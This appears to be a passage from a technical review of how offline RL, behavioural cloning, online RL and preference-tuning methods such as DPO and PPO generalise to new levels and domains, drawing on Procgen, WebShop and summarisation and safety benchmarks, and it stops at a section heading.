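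Three of the six methods learn by imitation. Behavioural cloning predicts the recorded action from the current screen image. The behavioural cloning transformer (BCT) also uses earlier images and actions from the same rollout. The decision transformer (DT) takes the same inputs as BCT plus the total reward still to come. At test time the experimenters set this total high, and the network predicts actions consistent with it.

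The other three are offline RL methods, which learn action values and differ in how they treat actions missing from the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) chooses only among actions that appear in the data for similar states. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a loss term that counteracts overestimated values. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of the best action in a state without evaluating any action outside the data. All six networks had about 1 million parameters.

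### Results on expert data

The table gives average returns for seven of the games after training on the 1-million-transition expert dataset. The first number in each cell is the score on training levels and the second is the score on new ones. The PPO column gives the average return of the recorded play, which was all on training levels.

| Game | Recorded PPO play | Cloning | BCT | DT | BCQ | CQL | IQL |
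|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.64 | 9.48 / 8.26 | 9.32 / 7.66 | 9.42 / 8.08 | 8.28 / 7.02 | 8.58 / 7.22 | 8.52 / 7.74 |
| Climber | 8.53 | 8.27 / 4.91 | 8.35 / 3.49 | 7.98 / 3.58 | 2.19 / 0.87 | 1.89 / 0.98 | 5.22 / 2.33 |
| Heist | 7.97 | 7.78 / 2.42 | 7.00 / 1.90 | 7.32 / 1.78 | 3.96 / 0.48 | 3.74 / 0.44 | 5.02 / 0.58 |
| Maze | 9.22 | 9.00 / 4.46 | 8.08 / 4.26 | 8.74 / 3.88 | 7.78 / 2.48 | 7.34 / 3.04 | 7.48 / 2.68 |
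| Miner | 12.46 | 12.36 / 7.85 | 11.10 / 1.53 | 11.42 / 1.47 | 8.30 / 1.46 | 6.98 / 2.21 | 8.48 / 1.66 |
| Bossfight | 8.10 | 7.16 / 5.87 | 1.11 / 0.35 | 1.01 / 0.52 | 7.40 / 6.53 | 8.57 / 8.13 | 8.45 / 7.62 |
| Starpilot | 27.69 | 20.91 / 17.69 | 14.39 / 10.90 | 14.39 / 10.72 | 25.94 / 22.21 | 26.36 / 22.42 | 24.11 / 22.88 |

Cloning had the highest test score of the six methods in 12 of the 16 games. CQL or IQL scored highest in the other four, which were Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot. Mediratta and colleagues plot PPO's test scores but don't tabulate them. They report that the offline RL methods failed to match PPO in more than half of the games.

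The low test scores have different causes. In Climber, CQL scored 1.89 on its training levels, compared with 8.53 in the recorded play. It had hardly learned the game, so its score of 0.98 on new levels is weak evidence about generalisation. In Miner, the decision transformer failed to generalise. It came within about a point of the recorded play on training levels but scored only 1.47 on new ones. Cloning had almost the same training score in Miner and scored more than half of that on new levels.

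On training levels, cloning came within 5% of the recorded average or exceeded it in nine of the 16 games, while CQL did so in two. A good part of offline RL's shortfall therefore arises in training. In at least those nine games, cloning falls short mainly on new levels, which shows that a clone can nearly match its PPO teacher on the 200 training levels without learning to play new ones as well as the teacher does.

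### Mixed data and single levels

On the mixed Procgen dataset, cloning had a higher test score than all three offline RL methods in 12 of 16 games, and the four exceptions were the same as before. This differs from earlier work on single environments, where offline RL usually did better than cloning when the recorded play was uneven. Offline RL has an advantage on such data because it uses the rewards.

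Cloning ranks above offline RL on test score, but not on generalisation gap. On the mixed data, all six methods had similar gaps on average, which Mediratta and colleagues take as a sign that the methods generalise about equally well and that cloning simply learns better from many levels at once. In Heist, cloning had a much larger gap than CQL. Its score fell from 6.43 on training levels to 2.37 on new ones, while CQL's fell from 1.60 to 0.50. Choosing by the gap would therefore favour CQL, even though it scored only about a fifth as much as cloning on new levels.

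Another experiment tested whether errors in the implementations of BCQ, CQL and IQL could explain the results. Every method was trained and tested on one level at a time, using two different levels of each game. On one of these levels, most methods trained on expert data did about as well as PPO in most games. With mixed data, offline RL matched or beat cloning in most games on that level, as earlier studies would predict. On the other level, offline RL matched or beat cloning in only 9 of 16 games, and PPO scored zero in some games. So the implementations work, but learning from many levels together hurts their performance.

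### More levels or more data

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the dataset at 1 million transitions and raised the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 in steps. Scores on training levels hardly changed. Scores on new levels rose substantially for all six methods, narrowing the gap with training levels, even though the data covered each level much less thoroughly. Spread evenly, 1 million transitions come to 5,000 per level with 200 levels and only 10 with 100,000, which is less than a full rollout in most games.

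The teacher also changed with the number of levels. For each number, the researchers trained a new PPO agent on that many levels and recorded its play. An agent trained on 100,000 levels generalises better than one trained on 200, and it may rely on strategies that work on any level instead of memorised routes. Its clone would then learn those strategies too. Recording the 100,000-level agent on only 200 levels would separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the number of levels recorded, but the paper doesn't include this test.

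Adding data without adding levels helped little. With 200 levels and expert play, going from 1 million to 10 million transitions raised both training and test scores slightly and left the gap between them about the same. This comparison is also imperfect, because training on the larger datasets ran for a fixed three passes through the data, whereas training on 1 million transitions continued until the validation score stopped improving. But the difference between the two experiments is large, and it agrees with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that online agents also need thousands of levels to close the gap.

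### How much of PPO's lead comes from being online?

PPO trained on 25 times as much experience as the standard offline dataset contains, and it could try any action and learn from the result. The offline methods learned only from a fully trained expert's play, which contains few mistakes and few recoveries from them.

Mediratta and colleagues trained the offline methods on 1, 5 and 10 million transitions sampled from PPO's own training run, which partly tests whether PPO's lead comes from having more experience. The methods did very poorly on both training and test levels, with normalised scores close to zero or below it. This is unsurprising for cloning, since the agent cannot yet play well during most of a training run. It is a more serious failure for offline RL, because the data include rewards and PPO became an expert from the same run. The methods still had less data than PPO, since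 10 million transitions are less than half of the run. But they did far worse than with 1 million transitions of expert play, so the amount of data alone cannot explain PPO's lead.

Mediratta and colleagues attribute PPO's lead to the wider range of states it visits while collecting its own data. This would explain why a clone can match the expert on familiar levels but fail on new ones, where a slightly wrong move soon leads to a position missing from the expert's recordings. The improvement from training on more levels is consistent with this explanation, but that experiment didn't vary the range of positions within a level. A more direct test would start the expert from awkward positions on the same 200 levels, so that the recordings included its recoveries.

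Cloning may also do worse because it learned from imperfect PPO agents. In Leaper, for instance, the recorded play averaged only 2.71. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) avoids this problem in a navigation task by using optimal demonstrations from a shortest-path planner. PPO and behavioural cloning trained in the same scenes, with the same starting points and goals. The paper still concludes that RL generalises better to unseen scenes, so imperfect demonstrations cannot be the whole reason for cloning's disadvantage.

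### WebShop

The benchmark's second half, which uses the simulated online shop WebShop, compares offline methods with one another on new instructions. It has no online RL baseline, so it can't show whether online RL would do better.

The researchers trained behavioural cloning, BCQ and CQL on 398 human demonstrations. They left out the two transformer methods because the shop's pages were too long for the networks' input, and they left out IQL because the available actions differ from page to page. A separate pretrained model wrote the search queries, so the policies only had to choose among links, options and the "buy" button.

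Cloning had the highest average score on both training and test instructions. BCQ made slightly more perfect purchases on the training instructions, apparently because it bought only when it was highly confident, while cloning also collected partial credit for near misses. On the test instructions, cloning made the most perfect purchases. Its training and test scores were close, but this depended on stopping training early. With longer training, all three methods improved on the training instructions and got worse on the test instructions.

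A second set of WebShop datasets, recorded from an imitation policy, ranged from 100 to 10,000 rollouts. Scores rose markedly up to about 500 rollouts and changed little after that. The larger datasets also contained more distinct instructions, so this experiment, unlike the Procgen one, cannot separate the effect of size from that of diversity.

### Why offline RL might do worse than cloning

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the cause is pessimism about actions missing from the data. This pessimism is sensible in the environment that produced the data, but almost every state in a new level is unfamiliar, so it may push the policy towards poor default actions. A clone instead takes the action that went with the most similar training state. The paper presents this explanation as a belief and does not test it. One test would be to weaken the pessimism and see whether test scores rise.

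Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to pooling data from different levels. If the records do not identify the level, an algorithm cannot distinguish them from records of a single "average" environment, and it learns the best policy for that environment. A version of their example has three doors and two levels that look identical. In level V, the left door gives a reward of 1, the middle door 0 and the right door −1. In level W, the left door gives −1 and the other two give 1. The recorded expert nearly always goes left in V, occasionally trying the middle door, and always goes right in W. In the pooled data, left and right have always given 1 and the middle door has always given 0. Offline RL therefore avoids the middle door and gets an average reward of 0 across the two levels, although always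 choosing the middle door would get 0.5.

This example shows how pooling can mislead offline RL, but it doesn't show that cloning avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues present it as a reason why cloning might generalise better than CQL, but a clone of the pooled data would go left about half the time and right the other half, so it would also earn roughly 0. The example also depends on levels that look the same, whereas a Procgen screen usually shows much of how a level differs from others.

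Their remedy is to keep pessimism but apply it separately in each training environment, and then choose the policy with the best average pessimistic value. They prove that its shortfall, compared with the best single policy for all environments, is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i ,$$

where $n$ is the number of training environments, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different policies the algorithm can choose from, and $u_i$ is the uncertainty that the data from environment $i$ leave about the best policy's actions there. More rollouts from the same levels reduce only the second term. Going from 200 to 100,000 levels divides the first by about 22. This resembles the Procgen results, but only up to a point. With 10 transitions per level, separate estimates for each level would be nearly worthless and the second term would be large, yet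 the Procgen methods did best in that setting. They trained one network on all levels, so what it learned in one could help in another.

The paper contains no experiments. The abstract of Wang's (2025) thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*, mentions large improvements over earlier offline RL on Procgen, but the thesis chapter on these methods has no experimental section.

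### Pessimism and symmetry

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer argue in *Generalization in offline RL* (July 2026) that pessimism does harm when it treats equivalent situations differently, and that how much pessimism there is matters much less. Their result goes against the idea that too much pessimism is the problem.

The test case is a simulated arm with two joints. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the arm must bring its hand to the centre. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements solve the task, so each action should have the same value at every shoulder position. The policy trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested at positions all around the circle.

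In the first experiment, the researchers skipped offline learning and trained networks directly on action values that they had set too low by a chosen amount. In one condition they lowered the values the same way at all four positions, and in the other the lowering differed between positions. The maximum return was 1.

| Largest underestimate | Symmetric: training / test | Asymmetric: training / test |
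|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.23 |

The row for an underestimate of 1 gives the cleanest comparison, because both networks were perfect in training and only the symmetric one stayed nearly perfect at new positions. In the last row, the asymmetric network had also failed to learn the training positions, so its 0.23 only partly reflects a failure to generalise. Very mild pessimism did worse than strong symmetric pessimism, probably because strong pessimism about bad actions widens the gap between the estimated values of the best action and the others, so small errors at a new position are less likely to change the choice.

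Weltevrede and colleagues also prove a general version for infinitely wide networks. If the pessimistic values respect the symmetry and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the policy is optimal in the test environments with high probability, however large the underestimates are. They also prove that in some problems a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric set of values must generalise worse than an extremely pessimistic symmetric one.

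Offline data with uneven coverage can easily create the harmful kind of pessimism, which is uneven too. For example, if the recordings show a useful movement many times with the shoulder at the top of the circle but never with the shoulder on the right, a pessimistic algorithm will lower the value of that movement only on the right, although it works equally well in both places.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained IQL on recordings from a single shoulder position. With mixed-quality data, it scored 0.34 at new positions. Adding copies of the data rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees raised this to 0.68. A third method, which used the original data for the main loss and penalised the policy for giving different outputs for a scene and its rotated copy, scored 0.96. With expert data, the three scores were 0.49, 0.94 and 0.98, so the penalty helped more with the mixed-quality data.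 CQL showed a similar pattern.

The method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, which is easy for a rotating arm and harder for most Procgen games. Turning a CoinRun level on its side, for example, changes the game because the character still falls downwards. The main experiments also compare only versions of offline RL, so they do not show whether symmetric pessimism would make offline RL outperform cloning.

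### When theory favours offline RL

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derive conditions under which offline RL should win in a single environment. They consider tasks in which the total reward of a rollout is at most 1, as when an agent either succeeds or fails once. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

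$$\underbrace{\frac{(C^{*}-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}}_{\text{cloning}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^{*}|S|H}{N}}_{\text{conservative offline RL}} .$$

$N$ is the number of recorded transitions, $|S|$ the number of states and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective length of the task. $C^{*}$ measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. It equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy.

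With 1,000 states, an effective length of 100, 10 million transitions and perfect expert data, the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline RL. If $C^{*}$ rises only to 1.01, cloning's bound jumps to 0.51, while that of offline RL stays at about 0.11. The extra 0.5 grows with the length of the task, and more data does not remove it, because a clone of an imperfect expert remains imperfect. Noisy data and long tasks therefore favour offline RL. Kumar and colleagues find that offline RL also has an advantage with near-perfect experts if only a few states are critical, meaning that the policy must act as the expert does in those states but mistakes elsewhere matter little. With perfect expert data and no such structure, neither method can be expected to beat the other.

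These results fit Procgen's single-level experiments, where offline RL caught up with cloning once the data included weaker play, but they do not carry over to new levels. The analysis assumes that a cloned policy acts at random in any state missing from the data, and offline RL can do no better in those states without further assumptions. Nearly every screen in a new level is missing from the data, so the outcome depends on how each network extrapolates, which the bounds do not cover.

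Offline RL can still do better than imitation in some new environments. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) tests policies that adapt to a new task using a record of their own earlier attempts. The imitation baseline, Algorithm Distillation, learns to predict the actions in other agents' learning histories. In simulated control tasks held out from training, it averaged 61.5 in the first rollout after training on the datasets labelled "early". A version of IQL averaged 150.9, and a value-learning method with an added cloning term averaged 173.2. Without that term, the same value-learning method averaged 74.7, so much of the benefit came from combining value learning with cloning. The ranking of cloning above offline RL on Procgen therefore does not hold in all new environments, and it did not hold in four of the Procgen games.

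### Later work on Procgen

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) tested the same six offline methods again on seven Procgen games. The data came from 200 levels and combined expert, medium and random play, again with 1 million transitions per game. Cloning beat BCQ, CQL and IQL on new levels in all seven games, sometimes by a wide margin. In Miner, it scored 4.68, while none of the other three scored more than 0.50. This is a useful replication with new data, but the choice of games was selective. The seven include none of the four in which offline RL had won before, and the researchers picked most of them partly because offline methods had done badly there.

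The paper's own method, IMAC, does better than cloning. It uses the recorded data to train a world model, a network that predicts the next screen image, the reward and whether the rollout ends. A new policy then learns by RL inside this model. The policy can try actions that nobody recorded, but their consequences are only the model's predictions. IMAC trains more often from starting points where the policy recently did better than its own estimate.

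| Test score | CoinRun | Ninja | Jumper | Maze | CaveFlyer | Heist | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.31 | 4.22 | 3.92 | 4.03 | 3.12 | 2.10 | 4.68 |
| World model, random practice | 5.36 | 4.33 | 4.11 | 4.62 | 3.02 | 2.19 | 4.55 |
| World model, selected practice (IMAC) | 6.20 | 5.15 | 5.78 | 5.41 | 3.87 | 2.91 | 5.61 |

In the middle row, the policy practised in a world model from random starting points, and it scored about the same as the clone in most games and worse in two. Most of the improvement came from choosing what to practise, a technique that originated in online RL.

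Better data may matter as much as a better algorithm. IMAC scored 6.20 in CoinRun, while plain cloning reached 7.77 in the earlier benchmark, where the mixed dataset contained no random play. This comparison is rough because the experiments also differ in other ways. Güzel and colleagues do not report a PPO score on the same test levels, so it is unclear how much of the online lead IMAC recovers. IMAC also saves less computation than offline methods usually do, since training each policy took about four days on one graphics card.

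## Do offline preference objectives such as DPO transfer worse than RLHF with online RL?

DPO does not consistently transfer worse than online RL. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared five preference-training methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. In one setting, PPO and GRPO beat DPO by about 20 points on news articles after training on Reddit posts. DPO beat both when the preference data stayed the same but the earlier fine-tuning stage included some news summaries.

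### PPO against supervised fine-tuning

Early work on RLHF mostly tested models on the same kind of prompt they had trained on. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues also tested them on other kinds in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned the pretrained model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and used PPO to optimise the fine-tuned model against it. The test sets were held-out Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each of the model's summaries with a human-written reference, and the win rate is the percentage of cases in which it preferred the model's summary.

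The experiment also included best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This uses the reward model without changing the policy, so it helps show whether PPO's advantage comes from the reward model or from RL.

Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit and news, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. PPO therefore beat SFT on test score but not on generalisation gap. The reward model's accuracy was 75.8% on Reddit comparisons and 71.6% on news comparisons, where human annotators also agreed with one another less. If the reward model had become much worse on news, best-of-16 would have had a larger gap than SFT. Their gaps were the same, so the drop in best-of-16 probably came from the SFT model that generated the candidates.

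For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project on three sets of prompts: one resembling the training set, one drawn from a mixture of other datasets (AlpacaEval), and one of multi-step requests whose steps often build on each other (Sequential Instructions). PPO did best on all three and SFT worst. The generalisation gaps were about equal on AlpacaEval, but PPO's was much smaller on Sequential Instructions. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, PPO's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the prompts resembling the training set.

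The paper concludes that RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly under larger shifts. RLHF's higher test scores support the general claim well. The claim about larger shifts rests mainly on Sequential Instructions, because the move from Reddit to news was also a large shift and RLHF showed no such advantage in the generalisation gap there.

PPO differed from SFT both in using human preferences and in training on its own new answers. DPO uses the preferences without generating new answers, so comparing it with PPO comes closer to isolating the effect of online training. Rafailov and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale when they introduced DPO, training policies with both methods on Reddit summaries and testing them on CNN and Daily Mail articles. When the policies always chose the most probable next token, DPO's summaries won 36% of GPT-4-judged comparisons with the reference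 summaries and PPO's won 26%, although PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts. This was early evidence against the idea that DPO must transfer worse, but it covered only one shift and one implementation of PPO.

### Six methods and three shifts

Karouzos and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They trained each on a source domain and tested it on both the source and a target domain:

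- Reddit summaries to news summaries;
- questions from Reddit's AskEngineers forum to questions from its AskCulinary forum;
- harmful requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

Models were usually trained with SFT and then on preferences. The SFT data came from the source domain, the target domain or a mixture of both. The preference data came from the source domain, except in experiments where a larger model generated synthetic preferences for the target domain. Some DPO, KTO and ORPO runs skipped SFT and trained the pretrained model directly on preferences.

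GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and forum answers by comparing each output with a human reference, in random order. On 60 engineering questions, it agreed with individual human annotators 62–78% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on average. On 60 cooking questions, the figures were 62–80% and 77%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.22 and 0.55 for the judge and individual annotators. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but this agreement was only moderate. The researchers did not repeat this check for summaries, where the methods differed most.

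### From Reddit to news with Llama

The following table shows the win rates of Llama models trained only on Reddit data, with their gains over the untrained model.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | | |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | +14.60 | +20.11 |
| DPO without SFT | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | +44.90 | +42.13 |
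| DPO after SFT | 85.17 | 38.29 | 46.88 | +40.20 | +22.33 |
| KTO without SFT | 79.00 | 41.00 | 38.00 | +34.03 | +25.04 |
| KTO after SFT | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | +36.09 | +35.14 |
| ORPO without SFT | 64.22 | 47.60 | 16.62 | +19.25 | +31.64 |
| ORPO after SFT | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | +15.99 | +19.34 |
| GRPO after SFT | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | +17.60 | +42.82 |
| PPO after SFT | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −0.67 | +43.73 |

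DPO's win rate on news was 58.09, less than a point below GRPO's and 1.6 points below PPO's. DPO also improved on the untrained model by about as much on news as on Reddit, so the gap between the two only grew from 29.01 to 31.78. An early version of the paper contrasted DPO's gap with GRPO's 3.79 and concluded that the offline objectives had probably overfitted to features of the Reddit data, but most of DPO's gap was already present in the untrained model.

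If the goal is the best news summaries, these three runs give almost no reason to choose online RL over DPO. But a developer who tested only on Reddit posts would overestimate DPO's win rate on news by nearly 32 points and GRPO's by fewer than four. This comparison is imperfect because the Reddit and news references may differ in quality, and weaker references are easier to beat.

The methods also had different starting points. The DPO run that scored 58.09 on news started from the pretrained model, whereas GRPO and PPO started from a model already trained with SFT on Reddit. Starting from the same SFT model, DPO scored only 38.29 on news, about 20 points below GRPO. It raised the SFT model's win rate by 25.60 points on Reddit but only 2.22 on news, while GRPO raised it by 3.00 on Reddit and 22.71 on news. This matched comparison is much stronger evidence of over-specialisation than the gap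 of 31.78.

The other two offline methods behaved differently from DPO. After SFT, KTO added 21.49 points on Reddit and 15.03 on news, so most of its improvement transferred, while ORPO hardly changed either score. Skipping SFT raised the news score for DPO and ORPO but lowered it for KTO. Among models that started from Reddit SFT, the online methods had the best news scores. But DPO without SFT did about as well, so these results don't show that DPO itself prevents transfer.

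PPO's result is difficult to explain because a policy normally improves first on the task it trains on. Its reward model was trained on preferences about Reddit summaries, yet PPO lowered the win rate on Reddit by about 15 points compared with SFT and raised it on news by almost 24. The study does not explain this pattern, and its tables give one figure per setting with no error range. An early version also gives the Reddit score for another PPO run as 31.87 in the text and 71.87 in the table. GRPO is the more convincing example of online RL here because it improved on both domains.

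### Changing the SFT data or the base model

The next table gives win rates on news for each kind of SFT data. In the first three columns for each model, all preference data came from Reddit. In the last column, a larger model supplied both the SFT examples and the preferences.

| News win rate | Llama: Reddit | Llama: mixed | Llama: news | Llama: artificial | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: mixed | OLMo: news | OLMo: artificial |
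|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.07 | 57.31 | 54.90 | 83.37 | 39.04 | 40.40 | 38.24 | 70.54 |
| DPO | 38.29 | 68.50 | 56.82 | 78.50 | 40.10 | 66.90 | 60.40 | 72.26 |
| KTO | 51.10 | 55.40 | 56.41 | 83.01 | 39.64 | 62.06 | 58.70 | 70.16 |
| ORPO | 35.30 | 57.03 | 57.10 | 82.38 | 54.00 | 56.60 | 43.74 | 71.45 |
| PPO | 59.69 | 58.10 | 60.14 | 61.42 | 41.70 | 42.92 | 43.00 | 60.92 |
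| GRPO | 58.78 | 60.74 | 63.09 | 80.19 | 42.80 | 55.87 | 52.14 | 68.89 |

With mixed SFT data, DPO had the highest news score for both models. It beat GRPO by about 8 points with Llama and 11 with OLMo. GRPO still had a smaller gap than DPO, at 7.20 compared with 19.22 with Llama and 16.58 compared with 20.88 with OLMo.

With Llama, adding news summaries to the SFT stage raised DPO's news score by 30 points and GRPO's by only two, which suggests that DPO depends heavily on its starting policy. One possible reason is that DPO learns only from recorded Reddit answers, so it may do little to correct a starting policy that has learned to summarise everything like a Reddit post. The reward implied by DPO's log-ratios may also score news summaries less accurately than a separate reward model would.

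The OLMo results differ from the Llama results. After SFT on Reddit alone, ORPO, an offline objective, did best on news, scoring about 11 points more than GRPO. DPO and KTO scored about 40 on both domains, close to the untrained model's 41.78 on Reddit and 39.14 on news. Their gaps between the two domains were around one point, smaller than GRPO's 8.30, but only because they had learned almost nothing on Reddit either. When the SFT data included news, DPO's win rate on Reddit rose from 41.10 to 87.78 with the same Reddit preferences. This suggests that something went wrong in the first DPO run, so that run is weak evidence about transfer.

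### Cooking questions

The cooking test showed little difference between the methods, and none improved on the untrained Llama's win rate of 61.37 by as much as one point. After the usual two stages of training on engineering questions, the preference-trained policies scored between 58.05 (PPO) and 62.00 (GRPO), with DPO at 61.96.

GRPO's gap of −7.11 is not evidence of good generalisation, because the untrained model's gap was already −6.78 and training changed the scores in both domains by less than a point. DPO gained about nine points on engineering questions but less than one on cooking, so little of its improvement transferred. Online RL had no clear advantage with OLMo either, as SFT alone scored 64.35 on cooking while PPO and GRPO scored about 58.

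Win rates also did not capture a difference in the content of the models' answers. In one example, a user asks whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour. A DPO model trained on engineering answers responds that they stop the bird from sticking and soak up fat that might smoke or catch fire. A model whose SFT data included cooking answers mentions stock, herbs and gravy. Karouzos and colleagues report that automated judges often rate such answers as similarly helpful. The training forum had influenced which points the model explained, and a general question about helpfulness was not a sensitive test of this influence.

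### Safety

To measure safety, the study reported the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. A useless but harmless reply passes this test, so the percentage does not measure whether the policy remains helpful.

KTO did much better than the online methods on OLMo. After SFT and preference training on cybercrime requests, it scored 65.74 on cybercrime and 61.56 on violence, compared with 46.34 and 46.63 for GRPO and 35.94 and 48.22 for the untrained model. GRPO therefore made the model safer on cybercrime but slightly less safe on violence. PPO barely changed the model, scoring 36.60 and 49.54 even after mixed SFT. With Llama, KTO scored 70.50 on violence without SFT, 35.50 after SFT on cybercrime and 64.10 after SFT on both categories. As in summarisation, how well the same offline objective transferred depended heavily on the SFT stage.

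A second comparison produced a different ranking. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained an SFT version of LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety preferences. They tested the resulting models on harmful requests from the training dataset and from two others, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. LLaMA-3.1-70B judged whether each answer gave unsafe help, and its safety judgements agreed with human annotators' 98.4% of the time.

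| Harmful requests answered unsafely | Training dataset | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO and PPO both transferred well, while KTO and ORPO did much worse on the new datasets, so the offline methods differed more from each other than DPO did from PPO. In these tests, DPO refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests and PPO at most 5.2%, so neither achieved its results by refusing everything. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO transfers poorly because its loss includes an SFT term.

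The SFT model had trained only on ordinary instructions, so its row is not a fair test of SFT as a method. Best-of-16 is a more informative comparison because it uses the same reward model as PPO but can only choose among answers from the SFT model. If all 16 candidates are harmful, even a good reward model can't prevent a harmful answer. PPO can make safe answers more likely, and it reduced unsafe answers on DataAdvisor to 2.0%, compared with 73.9% for best-of-16. But in the summarising experiment by Kirk and colleagues, best-of-16 did better than PPO, presumably because the SFT model already wrote some good summaries of most articles.

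Janiak and colleagues also measured factuality, meaning the accuracy and completeness of answers to ordinary instructions. From familiar prompts to AlpacaEval, PPO's score fell by 18.8 points and DPO's by 10.3. On Sequential Instructions, PPO fell by 2.2 points while DPO rose by 8.5. The methods scored similarly on familiar prompts, so DPO should also have the higher test scores. PPO did better on conciseness, falling by 6.0 points on AlpacaEval while DPO fell by 17.5. However, the human annotators agreed with the judge on conciseness only 63.2% of the time. DPO tended to write long answers, which helped when it refused a harmful request and offered alternatives but was a disadvantage on ordinary questions.

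The opposite results for PPO in the two safety comparisons probably reflect differences in training more than in transfer. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, PPO learned to handle harmful requests from its training dataset and carried this over to other harmful requests. In the OLMo experiments, it learned almost nothing that could carry over. Janiak and colleagues had also tuned PPO's KL penalty after seeing more false refusals when the policy moved far from its starting point. Both sets of results are compatible with PPO and DPO transferring about equally well on safety when both have learned the training task. But neither comparison shows how much the ranking would change if every method were tuned equally.

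### Using data from the target domain

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how developers adapt a model to the target domain matters more than the preference objective. The largest improvements came from pseudo-labelling, in which a larger "teacher" model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three answers to each target-domain prompt. The researchers labelled the teacher's answer as preferred and the original human answer as rejected. SFT trained the model to imitate the teacher's answers, the offline preference objectives trained it directly on the labelled pairs, and PPO and GRPO used a reward model fitted to those pairs.

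Pseudo-labelling greatly reduced the differences between objectives. Apart from PPO, the Llama policies all had news win rates between 78.50 and 83.37, and the OLMo policies between 68.89 and 72.26. Plain imitation of the teacher scored highest with Llama. PPO with Llama improved by less than two points over its Reddit-only run, so access to target prompts didn't help every method equally.

Training on only 10% of the pseudo-labels gave similar results. Llama's news score changed from 83.37 to 83.68 with SFT, from 78.50 to 77.08 with DPO and from 83.01 to 84.38 with KTO. Pseudo-labelling is therefore unlikely to have done better merely because the full news corpus, with 287,000 examples, was larger than the set of 92,000 Reddit pairs.

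However, these scores no longer measure transfer to an unfamiliar domain, because the policies had trained on other articles from the same news collection. The improvement shows that a developer who already knows the target domain can benefit from using its prompts, but not how well the policy would handle a third domain, such as legal documents.

The judge may also have favoured the teacher's style. In a check of 200 artificial pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's answer to the human reference 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cooking, so a student that imitates the teacher should do very well against those references. The researchers interpret this preference as confirmation that the artificial labels are good. The same result could occur if both models favoured complete, orderly answers more than human readers do. Only human judgements of the summaries could distinguish between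 these explanations.

Human-written news summaries helped too, but the order of training mattered. SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave Llama a news score of 56.40, compared with 35.22 for the reverse order. This is surprising because a model usually does best on the data it trained on last. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news damaged the summarising skill learned from Reddit. Adding a Reddit SFT stage between news SFT and Reddit DPO raised DPO's news score from 56.82 to 65.56, even though the extra examples came from the source domain. DPO seems to benefit from starting with a policy that can already handle both the target's style and the task in the preference data.

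### The cost in diversity

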